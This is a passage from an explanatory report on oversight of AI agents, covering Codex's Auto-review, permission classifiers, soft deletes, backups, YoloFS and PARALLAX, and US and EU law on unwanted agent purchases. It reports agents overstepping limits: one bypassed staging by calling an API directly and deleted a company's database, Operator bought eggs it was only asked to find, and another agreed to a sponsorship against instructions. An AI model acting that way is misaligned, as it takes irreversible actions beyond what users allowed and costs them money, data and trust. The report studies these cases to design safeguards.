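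A web agent can't use this method for its most important actions. Caper can rehearse a deletion because it holds a complete copy of the files, but a shop is outside that copy and would treat a rehearsed order as a real purchase.

### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. It differs mainly in that it reviews only requests to go beyond the limits of Codex's sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, those limits stay the same whether a person or the reviewer approves the requests.

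Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

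The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. That rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83% on real examples, for the same reasons that 17% and 81% can't be compared.

The reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on real requests is also hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, and they acknowledge that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. The rate therefore shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users approve, but not that its approvals are right.

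Codex has a gap similar to auto mode's, since an agent can damage the files in its designated folder without review. The sandbox also saves a web agent far fewer checks than a coding agent, which can do most of its work on local files. A shopping agent has to use outside websites from the first step, so a boundary around the computer doesn't separate its browsing from its buying.

### What the request leaves open

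A classifier does best when the user's words make clear whether an action is allowed. Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them, so a classifier that compared the order with his messages would have had good grounds to stop it. The same applies to the sponsorship that Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to against his instructions.

Even then, models vary in how well they apply a stated permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models on the same operation under different authorisations. Across 24 pairs of such cases, one model judged both cases correctly in only four pairs and another in 23.

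Purchases often depend on something the user never said. Suppose a user asks for a kettle for less than £40, and the agent is about to order one for £38.49. A classifier can confirm that the item is a kettle and that the total is within the limit, but it can't tell whether the user would prefer the plain one for £25, or would decide not to buy one after seeing what £38 buys. The user may not know either until they see the choice on the screen, and a better model wouldn't help, because the user hasn't decided yet.

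If the classifier blocked the order, the agent would find another kettle that the user hasn't chosen either. It would be better to ask for confirmation than to refuse, as Ji and colleagues suggest for high-risk actions that the user may well have authorised. For a shopping agent, the classifier could block orders that contradict the request and send the others to the user. Users make mistakes too, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had sent them.

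Users can make their initial request more specific. "A white electric kettle for less than £40, delivered by Friday" gives the classifier three more things to check and would rule out the kettle that only works on a gas hob. But specifying a kettle completely would take the user longer than answering one prompt about a particular kettle at a particular price.

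## Can the effect be undone, and who pays if it cannot?

People and permission classifiers both let bad actions through, so some mistakes will happen wherever a designer places the checks. The alternative is to let the agent act and make sure someone can reverse the result. With files and databases, this is mostly an engineering problem, because whoever stores the data can also keep a copy. With purchases, the user needs a shop or bank to cooperate, and the law determines how far the shop or bank must do so.

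### When an undo can replace a prompt

Recovery changes one term in the earlier rule for when to ask, *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*. Let *q* be the chance that someone notices a mistake while it is still reversible, and *k* the cost of reversing it. The loss from an unwanted action then falls from *L* to

*L*′ = *qk* + (1 − *q*)*L*

A rough value for *q* is 83%, the share of file accidents and attacks in which users noticed the harm at once, among those where Zhong and colleagues could determine this. Suppose restoring the data costs $5, there is a 0.5% chance the user doesn't want the deletion, and the user catches 60% of bad actions when asked.

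| Value of the data | Value of a prompt without an undo | Value of a prompt with an undo | Cost of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $1.50 | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| $50,000 | $150.00 | $25.51 | $0.50 |

For the $500 folder, the undo makes the prompt unnecessary. For the $50,000 database, the designer should keep both the undo and the prompt, because a 17% chance of noticing too late is still expensive. Even if users noticed in time in 99% of cases, the prompt would be worth about $1.51. The cost of restoring the data hardly matters in either case, so a designer gains more from a longer undo window or a clear notice than from a faster restore button.

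### Railway's 48 hours

A soft delete is the simplest kind of undo. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's 48-hour soft delete covered deletions made through the dashboard but not those made through the API. A Railway employee pointed out in *Postgress volume lost* that the API's documentation warned that a deletion would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

Abdelwahab explains that the difference existed because automated build and release scripts relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests exactly. Developers normally write and test such scripts beforehand, but an agent using the same API may send a request it composed a second earlier.

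Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026). According to Abdelwahab, the company now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

An administrator has to restore a deleted volume through a link that Railway sends by email, according to an automated reply from the company in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The link cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its original state. Until an administrator uses it, the volume is frozen and the customer's service stays down. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, an administrator has until six on Sunday evening to restore it. Jer Crane noticed his loss well within that time and could have recovered the database himself.

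A soft delete can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, reported that Railway's delete command didn't work. It had worked, but the volume still appeared in the list during the 48-hour delay, which the success message omitted, so the customer kept repeating the command. An agent that checked the list could also conclude that the command had failed and look for a more drastic way to delete the volume. The success message should therefore include when the data will disappear and how to get it back.

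Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, much longer than 48 hours. Programs can restore items as well as delete them, so an agent could correct its own mistake. But users can also empty the trash immediately, and an agent with that permission could delete the data permanently. Administrators should let an agent move items to the trash but not empty it.

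### Copies and staged changes

Soft deletes don't help when an agent overwrites data. If an agent sets every price in a shop's database to zero, there are no deleted records to restore, so the shop needs an earlier copy of the data. A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment so that the system can return to it. A backup is a copy that the owner keeps separate from the original, ideally in another place.

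Restoring a backup erases whatever changed after it was made. In February 2026, Railway's *Backups* offered a schedule that owners could switch on, with daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If the daily copy runs at midnight and an agent damages the database at five in the afternoon, the owner loses 17 hours of orders by restoring that copy. If nobody notices for ten days, the daily copies from before the damage no longer exist, and the owner has to use a weekly copy, which may be up to seven days older than the damage.

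Backups also have to survive the mistake. An agent that can delete both the database and its backups with one token can erase them all in one request. At PocketOS, Railway's off-site disaster backups survived the agent's request.

Staging works earlier than either method. The system collects proposed changes, shows them to the user, and applies them only when the user makes them final. Railway's dashboard does this with changes to a project, and Railway's own agent stages destructive operations for the user to review. Abdelwahab describes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Staging protects only against changes made through it, and the PocketOS agent bypassed it by calling the API directly.

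### A file system that holds back every change

Zhong and colleagues tried to block such workarounds on a developer's own machine. Their system, YoloFS, replaces the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. Every program the agent starts has to use YoloFS, so the agent cannot avoid the safeguard by choosing a different delete command.

When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and keeps a map of which version the agent should see. The agent can therefore edit, test and delete as usual without changing the user's real files. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or removed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent cannot commit its own work, so at the end the user sees the combined changes and either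 commits them to the real files or discards them.

A snapshot can't undo an agent reading a secret, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive places, such as the user's home directory outside the project. The question names the file instead of the command. Users can turn their answer into a standing rule for that file or folder, which then applies to every command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for checking code also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten of the tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It saw the list of changes, but nobody had told it to look for destructive ones.

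In the other three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. A setup script replaced the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones safe. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but no people took part in the test. "Deleted: src/" is much easier to understand than a script, though a hurried user might also think the deletion was normal and accept it.

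The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. After a long job, the final list might contain hundreds of files, and a user could approve it as carelessly as they would approve a string of prompts.

Zhong and colleagues gave several coding agents 112 routine file tasks, such as copying or searching. A script answered each permission request with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

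| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without making it less successful. But the count includes only interruptions where the agent had to wait for an answer, so it leaves out the final review. Each task was also a single operation, so the figures don't show how much review a day's work would need.

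YoloFS could not have reversed the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent sent its request over the network to another company's computers. It might have asked for permission before the agent read the token, but only if the file containing the token was outside the project folder.

### Where a local snapshot stops

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for personal agents and discusses this limit. Before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, a component called Chronicle saves the old contents. The user can restore them with a command, and the agent cannot alter the saved copies. By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If each overwritten file uses one snapshot, an agent that overwrites 150 files could push out the first 50 copies before anyone notices.

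Chronicle saves a copy only before actions that the system recognises as destructive, whereas YoloFS holds back every change to a file. Fokou's tests measured how well the wider system blocked attacks, how often it raised false alarms and how long its checks took, so they don't show how reliably Chronicle restores what an agent has damaged.

Fokou writes that rollback works only within the system's own "domain of control" and may not reverse sent emails, published messages or requests to outside services. He recommends that a person approve such irreversible actions. Payments belong in the same category, although he doesn't list them. If an agent buys something online, restoring the laptop from the previous night's backup would remove the order confirmation from its disk, but the shop would still have the order and the money.

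Designers can keep some actions reversible a little longer by delaying the step that affects the outside world. An email program that waits ten minutes before sending lets the user cancel the message during that time. A shopping agent could likewise fill a cart, wait until the evening, and place the order only if the user hasn't removed anything. This works better for a kettle than for a concert ticket, which may have sold out by then.

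### Getting the money back

After an order goes through, the buyer can try to cancel it before dispatch, return the goods after delivery, or dispute the charge with the card issuer. Cancellations and returns depend on the shop's rules and local law. In a dispute, the issuer investigates and may credit the cardholder and take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback.

In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide to American rules, the law firm Goodwin expects shops to bear much of the cost of agents' unwanted purchases. American credit card law lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A buyer who merely dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to describe the problem in those terms. Shops with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large shops can use contracts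 to make the agent's provider cover these losses, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

American law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. According to FinIntegrity, a customer whose debit card is stolen is liable for at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days of receiving the statement.

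These limits apply only if the transfer counts as unauthorised. The definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, has several parts. A useful test of it is Luitel's example of an imaginary agent that ordered a shirt after its user had told it not to buy anything.

| Part of the definition | Applied to the shirt |
| --- | --- |
| A person other than the consumer started the transfer | Unclear, because an AI agent is not a person |
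| That person had no actual authority | The user had forbidden the purchase |
| The consumer received no benefit | Arguable if the user sends the shirt back |
| The consumer had not given that person the card, code or other means of access | Probably fails if the user gave the agent a card or a login |

A customer who gives someone a card is liable if that person spends more than they were allowed to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Official guidance on the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the question of liability between users and their banks largely settled.

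CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the American consumer finance regulator, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. A bank could argue that the agent is merely the customer's tool, so the customer started the transfer, or that the company running the agent is the person, and the customer gave that company access. The customer loses under either argument. But if the agent found a card number in a file that nobody had meant it to use, the customer could argue that they never gave the agent the card.

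Geoffrey Fowler would have had a weak case if he had paid for his eggs with a debit card. He had given Operator the login to an account with a saved card, and a bank might treat that login as a means of access. He also received the eggs, so he would struggle to show that he got no benefit.

Not all lawyers for banks share Goodwin's confidence. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly bear the risk of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is unclear how existing rules apply to payments by agents, though banks that want new rules to protect them have a reason to stress that uncertainty. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling card disputes, reported in November 2026 that it had found no guidance on AI agents from the consumer finance regulator.

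Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so it can be enough for the agent to look authorised to the seller. A shop that sees a valid login and a saved card has little reason to doubt the order. But credit card users also have the right to dispute charges for goods, so they are usually better off than debit card users after an agent's mistake.

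Businesses have less protection than consumers. For commercial payments and wire transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the bank follows a commercially reasonable procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A small firm that gives an agent access to its business account therefore takes a greater risk than a consumer who does the same.

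### Can the user claim against the agent's provider?

Goodwin sees the greatest legal uncertainty in disputes between the user and the company that supplied the agent. No American statute settles these disputes, so a court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

The hard cases involve requirements that the user never stated. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that any request for a ticket implies a journey the passenger can make. The provider could answer that it followed every instruction. Asking the user to approve the itinerary would prevent most such disputes, but Goodwin notes that it would also make the product less attractive.

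Visa now requires companies that offer payments by agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its users can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. Luitel reports that the bill would generally require certain agents that act for a user to log their actions in real time. It would also require the federal standards institute, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel's main objection is that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. Such records could help a user prove that they had forbidden a purchase, but a court would still have to decide who bears the loss.

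### An American rule for slips of the finger

Almost every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 10 covers mistakes in automated sales. Arizona's version, the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual escape the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. In a typical case, a customer types 100 instead of 10 and the shop's website accepts the order without showing a summary.

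The customer has to report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Under the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the parties cannot remove this protection by agreement, including through a shop's terms and conditions.

The rule is a poor fit for mistakes by shopping agents. It assumes that a person makes the error and the shop runs the software, but here the error comes from the buyer's software. Most shops also show a summary before payment, and an agent may click past it. The shop could reasonably say that it offered a chance to correct the order, and the user could reply that no person saw the summary. Section 10 doesn't address this case, and it leaves errors outside its specific rules to other law, including the general law of mistake.

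Users can't escape a contract merely because nobody was watching when their agent made it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

### What European buyers can do

The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 similarly requires online sellers to give customers a way to find and correct input errors before they order. The seller only has to offer the means, so a clear summary page will normally satisfy the rule even if the customer's agent ignores the page.

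The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires sellers to show the main features of the goods and the total price immediately before the consumer orders. The order button has to say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the order does not bind the consumer.

The directive requires the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that the order carries an obligation to pay. Legislators wrote this rule for a person looking at a screen, and it doesn't say whether an agent's click counts. If it does, the warning no longer reaches the person it was meant to protect. Otherwise, a shop might have no binding contract with anyone who uses an agent, even if its button is correctly labelled.

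For most goods bought online from a business, the consumer can avoid that argument by using the right of withdrawal, which lasts 14 days from delivery and requires no reason. The seller must then refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can wait until it receives the goods or proof of posting. The consumer normally pays to send the goods back. A 2023 amendment requires sellers to provide an online withdrawal function from 19 June 2026.

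The consumer needs no reason to cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the agent misread the request, exceeded its authority or chose something the consumer dislikes. But the exceptions include much of what people might want an agent to buy. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, so Fowler could not have returned his eggs under this rule. It also doesn't cover hotel rooms, rental cars or events booked for a particular date, passenger transport such as flights and trains, or purchases from private sellers on a marketplace.

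### One wrong kettle under both systems

Suppose a user asks an agent for an electric kettle costing less than 40 dollars or euros. The agent orders a kettle that works only on a gas hob, for 34 plus 4 for standard delivery. The shop's page described the kettle correctly and showed a summary, which the agent clicked past. Return postage costs 6.

| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
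| Is the payment unauthorised? | Probably not, since the user gave the agent the card | The right of withdrawal doesn't depend on this |
| Do the rules on input errors help? | Probably not, because the shop offered a summary | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Can the user return a sound kettle? | If the shop's policy or state law allows it | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| Typical cost to the user | $10 if the shop refunds only the price; $38 if it takes no returns | €6 |

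The American user could dispute the charge with a credit card issuer, but the case would be weak because the shop delivered what its page described. If the page had wrongly called the kettle electric, the case would be strong, and the shop should bear the loss. If the agent had paid 3 more for express delivery, the European user would also lose that amount, because the refund covers only the standard delivery charge.

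Either user might have a claim against the agent's provider for the remaining loss, but few people would pursue a company for €6 or even $38, so in practice small losses stay with the user unless the shop or the provider chooses to refund them. A user can limit losses by giving the agent a prepaid card with little money on it. After a first unwanted purchase, the user should remove the agent's access and tell the bank that the agent's payments are no longer authorised, because under Regulation E that notice can protect the user against later ones.

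### What no refund repairs

Some losses remain even if every shop and bank cooperates. If an agent leaks a password, changing it prevents further use but doesn't recover what a thief has already copied. Matt Robb could not change his home address so easily after Muse gave it to a stranger. Because leaks of secrets can't be fully undone, the check has to come before the agent reads the information or, at the latest, before it shares it.

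A missed date cannot be undone, even if the money or data is recovered. If an agent books a train for Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the train company may refund the €60 fare, but the passenger has still missed Tuesday's job interview. Similarly, Railway recovered the rental car bookings lost in the PocketOS deletion by Monday, but that was too late for the customers who had come to collect their cars on Saturday.
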